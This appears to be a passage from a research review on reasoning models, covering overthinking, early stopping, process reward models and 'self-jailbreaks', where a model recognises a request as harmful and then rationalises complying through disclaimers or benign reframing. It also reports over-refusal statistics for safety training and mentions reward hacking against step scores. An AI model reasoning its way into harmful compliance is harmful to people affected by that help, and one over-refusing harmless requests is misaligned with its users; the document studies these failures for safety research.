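The researchers added "Wait" whenever the model would have finished before its limit, which probably encouraged it to reconsider explicitly. To check for this, they looked at 312 chains that had passed 8,000 tokens without such prompting, and found a similar fall in accuracy with length. But those chains came mostly from harder problems, and comparing them by length means comparing different questions.

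Zhou, Rong and Lin show how misleading such comparisons can be. Suppose four chains are running and three have the right answer. Two of those three finish, leaving one right and one wrong. Accuracy among the running chains has dropped from 75% to 50%, although no answer has changed. In tests of six models, this kind of selection caused every drop in accuracy among unfinished chains, while answers in the chains that were still running improved on average. The same caution applies to *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, which reports that longer chains and more review go with lower accuracy across ten reasoning models.

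The 80 cases are therefore better evidence of how models lose right answers than of how often they do. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, overall accuracy fell only slightly, from a peak of 55.8% with 12,000 tokens to 54.9% with 16,000, or about half a question on a 60-question test. The paper's counts of right-to-wrong changes also don't match their description. The paper says each count covers all changes from a given limit up to 16,000 tokens, so the counts should shrink as the starting limit rises, but they grow from 31 to 83.

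### Early stopping

Early stopping makes chains shorter, but so far it has not recovered many of the lost answers. Caldarella and colleagues tested a rule that makes the model give an answer after every step and ends the chain once the answer has stayed the same for a set number of steps.

| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Harmful-overthinking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
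| Same answer for five steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for two steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

A rule that stopped when two answers in a row agreed would end the triangle chain at 30 cm, before it moved to a wrong answer. But if a chain's answers ran 28, 28, 30, the same rule would stop at the wrong answer of 28. Two matching answers suggest that the chain has settled, but it may have settled on a wrong answer.

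The higher harmful-overthinking rates (H) in the table are difficult to explain. A shortened chain contains only some of the full chain's prefixes, so accuracy plus H should not exceed the full chains' total of 76.6%, but with the five-step rule it reaches 82.7%. The fall in accuracy is the more reliable result because it does not depend on how the researchers calculated H.

Kang and colleagues used a small detector to stop Qwen3-8B at its first written answer. A second small model predicted which questions would benefit from more reflection, and on those the chain ran to the third answer. Together they cut token use by 24.5% but lowered accuracy from 84.7% to 81.8%.

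Zhou, Rong and Lin describe what a better stopping rule would have to estimate. Let c be the chance that the model's current answer is right, and v the chance that its final answer will be right if it continues. Stopping now changes expected accuracy by

c − v

Many detectors estimate only v, the chance that a chain will end with the right answer if it continues. Two chains may both have a v of 50%, while the current answer has a 75% chance of being right in one and a 25% chance in the other. Stopping now raises the chance of a right answer by 25 percentage points in the first chain and lowers it by 25 in the second, but a detector that estimates only v can't distinguish the two cases.

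They also applied existing stopping rules to recorded chains, using 44 settings for a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 21 for one with 7 billion. None improved accuracy while using fewer tokens. Even using the answer key to stop at the ideal point would have added only 1.8 and 2.5 points of accuracy, though it would have saved 39% of the tokens. For small models on maths problems, the main benefit of early stopping is therefore that it uses fewer tokens.

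### Rewarding parts of a chain

The answer key is available during training, so developers can reward a model for finding the right answer and penalise it for abandoning that answer. *Know When to Stop* (Lee, Dai and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called DASH. Ordinary GRPO assigns a single advantage A to the whole chain, so if a triangle chain found the correct answer of 30 cm but ended at 34 cm, GRPO would penalise the steps that found 30 cm as well as the step that abandoned it.

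DASH searches the chain for written answers, such as "the answer is 30", and checks each one against the key. It splits the chain at these points and gives each segment its own advantage:

- A segment that leads from one written answer to a correct one gets +|A| × d. The factor d shrinks when the model keeps confirming the same right answer, so repeated checking earns less.
- A segment that leads to a wrong answer gets −|A| × w. The factor w rises from 1 to a maximum of 3 as the segment continues.
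- Text before the first written answer gets the ordinary advantage if the chain ends right. It gets a small positive advantage if the chain finds the right answer and loses it, and none if the chain is never right.

In the triangle chain, the work up to 30 cm would earn a little credit, and the text from there to 34 cm would receive a growing penalty. Before calculating A, DASH also gives partial credit to any chain that finds the right answer and then loses it:

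reward = reward for a wrong answer + δ × (1 − length after leaving the right answer / total length)

The constant δ sets the maximum partial credit. A chain gets less credit the longer it continues after moving away from the correct answer. Removing this partial credit lowered average accuracy by 2.9 points, more than removing any other component.

Lee and colleagues trained Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, with and without DASH. They also combined DASH with DR-GRPO, a variant of GRPO designed to remove a length bias. The table gives percentage accuracy, and the average covers four sets of maths problems.

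| Training | Average | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 55.65 | 60.5 | 46.1 |
| GRPO | 56.95 | 61.8 | 45.4 |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.48 | 62.1 | 47.2 |
| DR-GRPO | 58.13 | 62.2 | 50.3 |
| DR-GRPO with DASH | 59.45 | 65.3 | 47.5 |

DASH raised the average by 0.5 points with GRPO and 1.3 with DR-GRPO. With GRPO, it also added 1.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter model and 4.1 for a 14-billion-parameter one. Lee and colleagues found that models abandoned right answers most often on AIME 2025. In their table, DR-GRPO scored 2.8 points higher on that benchmark without DASH than with it, which contradicts their conclusion that DASH achieved the best result there.

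To see whether the reasoning itself had changed, they used a program to track six signals: repetition, hedging ("wait, no"), abandoned approaches ("let me try another way"), contradictions ("can't be right"), repeated calculation of the same number, and unusual length. The reward did not use these signals. Some of them carry information beyond length. For example, among the shortest fifth of Nemotron-4B's chains on AIME 2024, wrong chains repeated calculations about three times as often per 100 words as right ones.

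Adding DASH to DR-GRPO reduced abandoned approaches by 41% and hedging by 14%, while average length hardly changed. Contradictions rose by 13%, which Lee and colleagues interpret as productive error-checking. The evidence for this interpretation is mixed because contradictions and accuracy rose together on only two of the four problem sets. On AIME 2025, contradictions rose by a third and accuracy fell.

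DASH and prefix evaluation both need problems with a known answer, and DASH also needs chains in which a program can find the model's attempts at that answer. Neither method therefore transfers directly to a chain in which a model identifies a request as harmful and then reasons its way to complying.

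## Recognising harm and then arguing for compliance

Suppose a user asks a reasoning model for help with something plainly illegal. In its chain of reasoning, the model writes that the request is illegal and could hurt people. It then writes that the user may be a student doing research, and it gives the help. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (Mao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-jailbreak. A jailbreak is usually a prompt that a user designs to get past a model's safeguards, but here the justification for complying comes from the model's own chain. As in harmful overthinking, the model reaches a sound judgement and then abandons it.

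In one study's main test, 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses were self-jailbreaks, in which the model recognises that a request is harmful and then argues for complying anyway. Training methods that target the step where the model overrides its recognition of harm have made models much safer, but it is less clear that this step causes the compliance.

### Where the chain turns

Mao and colleagues divide a chain into three consecutive stages:

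- Risk awareness: the chain notes whether the request could be harmful.
- Risk analysis: it considers how serious the risk is and what the user might want.
- Response strategy: it settles whether and how to answer.

In the example, the remark about illegality belongs to risk awareness and the guess about a student to risk analysis.

Researchers gave several reasoning models 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests, many of them disguised. Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, judged the final responses. Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the risk-awareness stage of the model's reasoning explicitly identified a risk. An unsafe response counted as a self-jailbreak if that stage had identified a risk, and as a failure to identify the harm if it had not. Self-jailbreaks were the more common failure in every model.

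Mao and colleagues then read chains by hand and sorted the self-jailbreaks into three types.

| Type | What the chain does | DeepSeek-R1 | Range across five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Assumes that a disclaimer makes a harmful answer acceptable | 57% | 57–59% |
| Benign reframing | Treats the request as educational, theoretical or otherwise innocent | 41% | 37–41% |
| Logical fallacy | Draws a wrong conclusion from complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt | 2% | 2–5% |

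The automatic labels agreed well with those of two human experts. But the name "self-jailbreak" fits the most common type poorly. A model that mentions a risk and adds a disclaimer may never have concluded that it should refuse, so it has no such conclusion to overturn. Benign reframing is closer to the student example, and it accounts for about 38% of DeepSeek-R1's unsafe responses (41% of 93.7%).

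### A side effect of maths and code training

A model can start to do this after training that has nothing to do with safety. Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, compared reasoning models with the chat models that developers had built them from. On StrongREJECT, a set of 313 openly harmful requests, the chat models gave unsafe answers less than 5% of the time. After reasoning training on subjects such as maths and code, the rate was 60–95%. (This is a strict count, since it includes answers that were mostly unhelpful but contained one useful detail.)

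Yong and Bach had GPT-5 look for sentences that rationalise compliance, for instance by assuming the question is hypothetical. It found them in the chains behind 20–60% of the unsafe answers. This range is well below Mao and colleagues' 93.7%, but it includes the 38% for benign reframing. The prompts and models differ, so the match is only approximate.

s1.1-7B, one of the models, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained on 1,000 examples of reasoning in science and maths. Its training data contained none of the usual excuses, such as "maybe the user" or "hypothetical", so it did not simply copy them. The models could also still recognise harm. In more than 85% of self-jailbreaks, the chain correctly described the request as harmful or illegal. Yong and Bach also report that the models labelled 95–99% of the StrongREJECT prompts as unsafe when asked, but this is weaker evidence because the set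 contains no harmless prompts.

To see what had changed inside s1.1-7B, the researchers compared activations under opposite instructions, such as to always help or always decline. From the differences, they found one direction in the activations for compliance and another for perceived harmfulness. At the end of the prompt, before the chain of reasoning began, s1.1-7B scored high on compliance, while the original Qwen model scored low.

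They then examined 102 hand-checked cases in which a chain contained a self-jailbreaking sentence. They had the model rewrite that sentence from its first word until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking.

| Sentence | Change in compliance score | Change in perceived harmfulness score |
|---|---|---|
| Original, self-jailbreaking | +3.1 | −2.9 |
| Replacement | −0.2 | +0.1 |

Everything before the sentence was identical, so the sentence must explain the difference in scores. However, Yong and Bach did not report whether the final answers changed. A sentence about an innocent student might lower the harmfulness score merely because it describes something innocent. In another test, they shifted the activations towards perceived harmfulness just after a self-jailbreaking sentence, and the model refused more often. The direction can therefore influence the answer, but this test does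 not show how much the sentence had influenced the answer.

To fix this, Yong and Bach added 50 examples of safety reasoning to the original 1,000 and retrained the model from the start. Unsafe answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9% on StrongREJECT and from 90.7% to 19.7% on WildJailbreak, with no loss on maths and science questions. More examples of the same kind may not lower the WildJailbreak rate much further. For a Llama model, the rate was 24.6% with 50 safety examples and 21.4% with the full set of 1,000. Yong and Bach suggest including disguised requests in the safety data.

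About 37% of the retrained model's safe answers still followed a chain with a self-jailbreaking sentence. The model refused anyway, so such a sentence alone is not enough to produce compliance.

### Repairing the faulty part

Mao and colleagues' own remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, changes only the part of the chain that went wrong:

1. The original model responds to a harmful prompt. A prompted language model splits the chain into the three stages and labels the type of self-jailbreak, if there is one.
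2. The original model repairs its chain, following an instruction written for that type of fault.
3. It writes a new response based on the repaired chain.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on about 14,000 of these repaired examples.

The repair takes one of two forms. Safety Recomposition keeps the risk-awareness stage and rewrites the other two. In the student example, it might replace the guess with the observation that nothing in the request suggests research. Safety Backtrack keeps the whole original chain and adds a self-check, in which the model might note that the guess had no basis and that it should refuse.

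Safety Backtrack creates a problem for training. Ordinary fine-tuning teaches a model to predict every token of an example from the tokens before it, so the model would also learn to write the bad guess. Mao and colleagues avoid this by masking the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), summed only over tokens t in the self-check and the response

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is all the text before it. The faulty step stays in y₍<t₎, so the model reads it when predicting the self-check. But the sum contains no terms for the faulty tokens, so training does not reward the model for producing them.

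Masking reduced the share of prompts that led Qwen3-8B to give harmful answers. The share fell from 22.4% to 8.0% on WildJailbreak prompts, and from 59.8% to 26.8% on PAIR prompts, which another model had reworded to get past safeguards.

The table compares both forms of repair with four earlier methods on Qwen3-32B. Attack success is the share of harmful prompts that get harmful answers, averaged over five tests. The reasoning score averages GPQA, AIME 2024, MATH500 and a set of programming problems.

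| Training | Attack success | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.8% | 85.8% |
| SafeChain | 38.8% | 77.2% |
| SafePath | 28.2% | 72.7% |
| STAR-1 | 14.9% | 77.0% |
| SafeKey | 9.6% | 75.0% |
| Safety Backtrack | 9.9% | 83.6% |
| Safety Recomposition | 6.1% | 84.9% |

SafeChain trains on 40,000 examples with safe responses, while STAR-1 trains on 1,000 examples of reasoning from written safety policies. SafePath trains the model to start every chain with a fixed phrase about safety. SafeKey strengthens the model's internal safety signals at the sentence where it first judges the request.

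Safety Recomposition does best here on both measures, and it needs no masking because it has already removed the faulty text. For Qwen3-8B, however, SafeKey had a lower attack success rate (9.4% against 11.5%), although its reasoning score was 6.4 points lower. The baselines' reasoning scores also need checking, because the paper gives SafeChain and SafeKey identical results on both GPQA and AIME for Qwen3-32B, which may be a copying error.

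Mao and colleagues did not test whether the repaired models refuse harmless requests, and all their training prompts were harmful. This matters because a model can lower its attack success rate just by refusing more. In *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) measured both harmful compliance and refusals of harmless requests for two of the same baselines, using harder harmful prompts. On Qwen3-8B, STAR-1 cut harmful compliance from 86.9% to 41.0% but raised refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 45.5%. SafeKey cut harmful compliance to 56.3% and raised those refusals to 28.0%. They did not test Chain-of-Guardrail.

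It is also uncertain how much of the gain comes from repairing the chain. The training examples contain new, safe responses as well as repaired reasoning, and Mao and colleagues did not train a comparison model on the responses alone.

### Practice at recovering

Chain-of-Guardrail uses chains from the original model, and these become less typical of the model's mistakes as training changes it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-ReSET*, have the model practise on the mistakes it currently makes:

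1. During reinforcement learning, a guard model reads the chain and labels each token safe or unsafe in light of the text before it.
2. If the guard flags two tokens in a row, a program cuts the chain at the first flagged token and stores the opening.
3. The model later receives the same prompt with this unsafe opening already in its chain, and continues from there.
4. It earns a reward of 1 for a safe response to a harmful prompt, or for a safe response to a harmless prompt that is not a refusal. Anything else earns 0.

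New openings replace the oldest ones, so the store keeps up with the model. Training adjusts only the text the model adds, which has the same effect as masking the loss on the unsafe opening.

Zhang and colleagues trained on 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts. They checked for excessive refusals with XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The table gives their results for Qwen3-8B. DAPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm similar to GRPO, and RECAP adds a fixed set of unsafe openings to it.

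| Training | Safe responses on WildJailbreak | Harmless requests answered on XSTest | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0% | 98.8% | 60.0% |
| STAR-1 | 75.0% | 87.6% | 46.0% |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 98.5% | 60.0% |
| RECAP | 80.2% | 96.2% | 62.1% |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 96.4% | 62.3% |

Plain reinforcement learning accounts for most of the improvement on WildJailbreak, and training on the model's own unsafe openings adds another 12 points. XSTest may understate excessive refusal. STAR-1 refused 12% of XSTest's requests but 46% of the harmless requests in Ri and colleagues' larger collection, so Self-ReSET might also refuse more harmless requests there.

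A harder test inserted reasoning that gradually made a harmful request seem less serious. Two small DeepSeek-R1 models never recovered from this reasoning before training. After training with Self-ReSET, they recovered in only 23.5% and 37% of cases, but that was far more often than with any other method.

Zhang and colleagues also report a higher "recovery rate" on ordinary jailbreak prompts, meaning the share of unsafe chains that are followed by a safe response. A chain that stays unsafe to the end still counts as a recovery if the response refuses. This resembles the arithmetic errors that R1 models left uncorrected in their chains and fixed only in their responses.

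### Finding the harmful sentence

These repairs depend on another model to find the unsafe part of a chain. *HarmThoughts* (Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well detectors do this sentence by sentence. The researchers took 1,018 chains that an earlier project had marked as harmful or partly harmful, and sorted the 56,931 sentences in them under 16 labels. Some labels describe ways around a safeguard, such as suppressing a refusal or assuming an innocent motive. Others cover harmful instructions, genuine caution or filler. People labelled 691 sentences with good agreement, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the full set using examples from their work.

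Detectors could usually separate harmful sentences from the rest but had trouble identifying the kind of harm. Linear probes on the models' activations scored above 0.85 on separating harmful sentences from the rest, measured by F1 averaged equally over the labels, but only 0.46–0.50 with all 16 labels. On the 16-label task, Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the prompted models, scored 0.56, and a small Llama model fine-tuned on the labelled sentences scored 0.64.

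Part of the difficulty is that a sentence's label can depend on what follows it. "This activity is illegal" counts as caution if the model then refuses, but as an empty disclaimer if it goes on to help. The detectors judged each sentence separately. Including the earlier sentences would help in some cases, but if a monitor has to decide while the model is still writing, the later ones don't exist yet.

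The sentences that matter most for self-jailbreaks are also rare. Of the 56,931 sentences, 296 explicitly suppressed a refusal and 780 justified helping by assuming an innocent motive. In 70% of the chains that produced harmful content, Kakkar and colleagues found neither caution nor an excuse in the five sentences before that content first appeared.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that most unsafe responses come from a model reasoning its way out of a refusal. The model may have recognised the harm more than five sentences earlier in the chain, as Mao and colleagues' stages allow, but then the harmful content did not directly follow an explicit change of mind.

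### Cause or commentary

An overriding step could cause the compliance, or it could express a decision the model was already likely to make. In the second case, a monitor could still use the step as a warning sign, but removing it would not make the model safer.

The chain as a whole does affect some decisions. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, sampled five chains for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each chain, using four open models. Responses from the same chain agreed with one another more than responses from different chains for the same prompt, so the difference must come from the chains.

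They then selected prompts where the choice of chain mattered most and had two models continue from successive points in their chains. For a small DeepSeek-R1 model, the first sentence often determined the outcome. In one example, the model refused all 15 times when the chain began with "someone is asking me" about the crime, but almost always complied when it began with "I'm trying to figure out" how someone might commit it. In such cases, the decisive sentence comes before any argument about the user's motives. The decision formed more gradually in gpt-oss-20B, which had been trained to reason about safety policies.

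Ri and colleagues found signs of a decision even earlier. They trained a probe on the activations at the first token of the chain to predict whether the model would refuse. Across four open models, the probe's AUROC was 0.84–0.95, while the token's text had almost no predictive value. As with Yuan and colleagues' error probe, though, part of the probe's performance may reflect differences between prompts, so the chain could still decide the close cases.

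Ri and colleagues' test of individual passages addresses the question more directly. Three language models marked where a chain shifted from favouring refusal to favouring compliance, or the reverse. Ri and colleagues then cut the chain just before and just after each shift and sampled 100 responses from each point. The remark about a student has changed almost nothing if 97 responses comply before it and 98 after it, but it has probably contributed a lot if the numbers are 40 and 90.

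Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of the swings made no statistically significant difference. About three quarters occurred when at least 95% of the responses already agreed. When a swing had an effect, it nearly always moved the responses in the direction the text suggested.

This is good evidence that apparent changes of mind are often only commentary, but the percentages are not specific to self-jailbreaks. They combine swings in both directions, on harmful and harmless prompts. They are also based on what the model would answer if its reasoning stopped at the cut, and Zhou, Rong and Lin found that on maths problems such forced answers could be poor predictors of a chain's final answer.

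Turning off reasoning gives a rough idea of how much the chain matters overall. In Ri and colleagues' tests, 70–97% of prompts got the same majority verdict with and without reasoning. Mao and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers to 41.5% of prompts with reasoning and 30.9% without. Reasoning made the model less safe, but the harmful-answer rate without it was still about three quarters as high. Mao and colleagues classed nearly 80% of the unsafe cases they analysed as self-jailbreaks, but overriding steps probably caused a much smaller share.

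Yong and Bach's replacement experiment could show how much an overriding step contributes to compliance if it measured final answers. Researchers would use prompts that the model sometimes refuses and start from the point just before an overriding step. They would have the model finish many chains with the original step and many with a neutral replacement, then compare how often the responses comply. If the model complied 95% of the time with the original step and 90% with the replacement, the step would mostly describe compliance that would have happened anyway. A drop from 95% to 30% would mean that the step causes much of the compliance.

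The model might also write a new excuse a few sentences after the first one is replaced. Compliance would then not depend on that particular sentence, but it might still depend on the argument, so another condition would have to replace every later excuse as well. The reverse test would insert an excuse into chains that were heading for refusal. Yong and Bach did something similar when they added self-jailbreaking sentences to harmful prompts and got past other models' safeguards. Their result shows that these sentences can get a model to comply when they come from a user, but models can treat the same text differently in their own thoughts.

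Researchers could also remove the recognition of harm and see whether compliance rises. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026), which found that a small DeepSeek-R1 model tended to give ethical reasons in its chain when it refused, lists this test as future work.

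## Scoring each step of a solution

Detectors that label a chain sentence by sentence are new in safety work, but since 2022 researchers have trained models, called process reward models, to judge individual steps in mathematical solutions. An outcome reward model gives the whole solution one score and is trained only on whether the final answer was right. In an influential early test, a process reward model was better than an outcome reward model at picking correct solutions out of many. But a model that does this well can still be poor at finding the step that went wrong.

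### People label 800,000 steps

At OpenAI, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, built a process reward model in four stages:

1. A version of GPT-4 writes solutions to competition problems from the MATH dataset, one step per line.
2. A person who knows the final answer labels each step. A positive step is correct and makes progress, a neutral one is correct but makes none, and a negative one is wrong or unreasonable. The person usually stops at the first negative step.
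3. Another version of GPT-4 learns to predict these labels at the end of each step.
4. The researchers use this model to choose more solutions for labelling, then retrain it on the new labels.

In the last stage, they chose solutions that the model rated highly but that had wrong answers. Each of these solutions must contain an error that the model missed, so labels on them are especially informative. In smaller experiments, this selection made the labels about 2.6 times as useful as labels on random solutions. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. Only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the steps are correct.

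Lightman and colleagues tested the process reward model on 500 problems kept out of training, with 1,860 generated solutions to each. A reward model scored every solution, and the one it scored highest counted as its answer. They report that the process reward model's answers were correct on 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. On 234 newer exam questions in maths, physics and chemistry, the process reward model scored 72.9%, the outcome reward model 63.8% and the most common answer 61.3%.

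The two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the main test doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. In a smaller experiment that does, the researchers trained small models on identical sets of solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. The models trained on step labels did better than those trained on outcome labels at every size of training set.

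The large model still missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The question is how likely the bags are to end up with the same contents. The model accepted a solution that counted five favourable outcomes out of 30 and answered 1/6. But Bob has two balls of the colour Alice gave him and can return either one, so there are ten favourable outcomes and the answer is 1/3.

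### From step scores to a solution score

To rank whole solutions, a program has to turn the step scores into one number. Suppose a four-step solution has the scores 0.98, 0.97, 0.40 and 0.95. The two usual rules give:

product = 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.36

minimum = 0.40

Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores and interpreted the product as the probability that every step is correct. This is exact if each score is the probability that a step is correct given that all the earlier ones are. If the scores ignore the earlier steps, multiplying them assumes that errors are independent. Taking the minimum instead scores a solution by its weakest step and ignores how many other steps are doubtful.

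The product and minimum rules differ most on long chains. Twenty steps that each score 0.98 have a product of 0.67. A five-step solution with four scores of 0.98 and one of 0.75 has a product of 0.69, so the product rule ranks it higher despite its doubtful step. The minimum rule ranks the long solution higher, by 0.98 to 0.75. But the minimum rule gives the same score to ten steps that all score 0.7 as to nine that score 0.99 and one that scores 0.7, even though their products are 0.03 and 0.64.

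Lightman and colleagues found little difference between using the product of the step scores and using the minimum. Their system solved 78.2% of the problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum, but the minimum did better when they counted neutral steps as negative. Both rules are still in use. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), a paper on training process reward models from final answers, follows earlier practice by using the product for models that classify steps as right or wrong and the minimum for models that give other kinds of score.

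### Labels without people

In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) replaced expensive expert labels with a procedure that needs only the final answer to each problem. A program cuts a solution after a given step, and a language model called the completer finishes it several times. The program then counts how many continuations reach the right answer. The step's label can be hard, marking the step as good if at least one continuation succeeds, or soft, giving the share that succeed.

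This measures whether a model can still reach the answer from that point, which is not the same as whether the step is correct. Take the triangle chain that gives √169 as 16 and then uses 13. With eight continuations from each step, the counts might be:

| Last step kept | Is the step correct? | Right endings | Hard label | Soft label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. The square of the hypotenuse is 169. | Yes | 8 of 8 | Good | 1.00 |
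| 3. The hypotenuse is √169 = 16 cm. | No | 3 of 8 | Good | 0.38 |
| 4. The perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. | Right sum, but contradicts step 3 | 8 of 8 | Good | 1.00 |

Step 3 is wrong, but it gets a hard label of "good" because three continuations from it noticed the wrong root or silently fixed it. Phan and colleagues found that reasoning models often silently repair an error when it is easy to fix.

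With hard labels, sampling more continuations makes a wrong step more likely to be labelled good. If the completer repairs a wrong step in 10% of its attempts, at least one of four attempts will succeed 34% of the time, and at least one of eight 57% of the time. Sampling fewer continuations makes a correct step more likely to be labelled bad. If a problem is so hard that the completer succeeds in only 10% of its attempts from a correct step, all eight will fail 43% of the time, and all four 66% of the time. Wang and colleagues compared hard labels with human labels on 160 steps from school maths problems. The hard labels were 86% accurate with four continuations and less accurate with more, a decline they attribute to wrong steps being labelled good.

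When choosing among 256 solutions per problem from a Llama 2 model, Math-Shepherd picked a correct answer on 44.5% of MATH500 problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome reward model and 39.4% for a majority vote. As a training reward, it raised a Mistral model's score on MATH from 28.6% to 33.0%, while training on outcome scores raised it to 31.3%.

But the Math-Shepherd reward model was less useful for judging the Mistral model after helping to train it. Before this training, choosing solutions by their Math-Shepherd scores beat a majority vote on MATH500 by 2.2 points. Afterwards, it did worse than the vote by 1.2 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that the reward model was no longer good enough to supervise the stronger model. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that training a model directly on step scores also risks reward hacking.

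### Finding the first error

A judge can pick the right answer without knowing where a wrong solution fails, so *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could find the first wrong step. The researchers collected 3,400 solutions from 12 open models to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two olympiad-level sets. People with doctoral-level training in maths marked the first wrong step in each solution or reported that there was none. The researchers discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five annotators agreed. The discarded solutions may include many of the hardest to judge, so the benchmark could be easier than ordinary use.

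A judge gets credit for a flawed solution only if it names the exact step. The benchmark's F1 is balanced F1, calculated over flawed and sound solutions instead of single steps. The task stops at the first error, which avoids disputes over later steps that build on it. (It also treats all first errors alike, whereas a grader of proofs has to distinguish fatal errors from repairable ones.)

The Qwen team at Alibaba built ProcessBench and then used it to compare sources of labels. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model separately on step labels from continuations, from a prompted language model and from people. The last column of the table gives the share of problems solved when each model chose among eight solutions, averaged over seven sets.

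| Source of labels | Training examples | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of all four sets | Best of eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B as judge | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The first two rows use the same solutions, so only the labels can explain the difference between them. PRM800K leads despite having far fewer examples, but its lead is harder to interpret because it contains different solutions. Continuation labels worked best on easy problems and failed on hard ones, as expected from the two kinds of labelling error. On Omni-MATH, the model trained on continuation labels accepted only 54% of the sound solutions, while the model trained on the language model's labels accepted 95%.

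The three models scored about the same when choosing among eight solutions, and none beat a majority vote (66.2%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that this common test is a poor measure of step checking, because a judge can score well by preferring a right answer even when the reasoning is flawed. They also tested process reward models on ProcessBench solutions that had right answers but wrong steps. Every model from other developers located the first error in less than 30% of these solutions, on average across the four sets. Four of those models gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of solutions. Whether the step scores are combined by taking their product or their minimum, the lowest one limits the total, so the models were largely judging the answer.

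To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the continuations and the language model pointed to the same step as the first error, which left about 40% of the solutions. A model trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all of the language model's labels, with less than half the data. The team used this filter to build larger process reward models, which the table below lists with other process reward models and some prompted judges.

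| Judge | Type | F1, GSM8K | F1, Omni-MATH | F1, average of all four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (7B) | Step scores | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Qwen model trained on PRM800K (7B) | Step scores | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Written critique | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Written critique | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (72B) | Step scores | 87.3 | 71.1 | 78.3 |
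| o1-mini | Written critique | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

o1-mini, a reasoning model from 2024 with no special training for this task, did best. QwQ, another reasoning model, had the benefit of a vote over eight critiques, while o1-mini wrote only one. The comparison doesn't show that writing a critique is what helps, because the judges also differ in size and training.

Qwen's process reward model has remained a strong baseline. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) found it the best overall of the step scorers it compared on ProcessBench, and attributes this to the model's large set of step labels. But most open process reward models have learned only from maths. *LSR-Ben* (2026) sets the same task as ProcessBench for logical and scientific reasoning, and found only two open models that were trained to score steps entirely on subjects other than maths.

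The best way to combine step scores also depends on how the model learned them. A score from continuation training estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, so multiplying the scores counts much of the same uncertainty repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that, for these models, choosing solutions by the last step's score alone worked better than using the product or the minimum of all the scores. For models trained on labels from people or a language model, the product and the minimum worked better than the last score.

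### Inconsistent and missing steps

ProcessBench uses mistakes that models made naturally, so each judge faces a mixture of faults. Mittal and Arike (2026), in *C²-Faith*, planted one kind of fault at a time. They started with 450 chains from PRM800K in which people had labelled every step positive. In each chain, a language model rewrote one step from the middle so that it no longer followed, for example by changing "add 19x" to "subtract 19x", or "5! = 120" to "4! = 24", which is true but does not belong in that solution. The later steps stayed the same.

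Three judges did two tasks. In the first, they read the chain up to the altered step and decided whether that step followed from the earlier ones. In the second, they read the whole chain and had to locate the inconsistent step, if there was one. Mittal and Arike repeated both tasks with the original chains to count false alarms.

| Judge | One step: altered steps flagged | One step: sound steps flagged | Whole chain: altered chains flagged | Whole chain: exact step found | Whole chain: sound chains flagged |
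|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 82.7% | 11.4% | 89.3% | 57.6% | 54.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 94.7% | 29.6% | 88.4% | 55.8% | 49.3% |
| o4-mini | 92.0% | 10.4% | 94.2% | 68.0% | 40.4% |

When the judges knew which step to check, o4-mini did well, but DeepSeek raised many false alarms along with its high detection rate. When judging whole chains, even o4-mini rejected about two in five sound ones. Its accuracy was 68.0% on altered chains and 59.6% on sound ones, which gives an F1 of about 64 by ProcessBench's formula. Some of the false alarms may be genuine errors that the PRM800K labellers missed, since the experiment treated their labels as correct.

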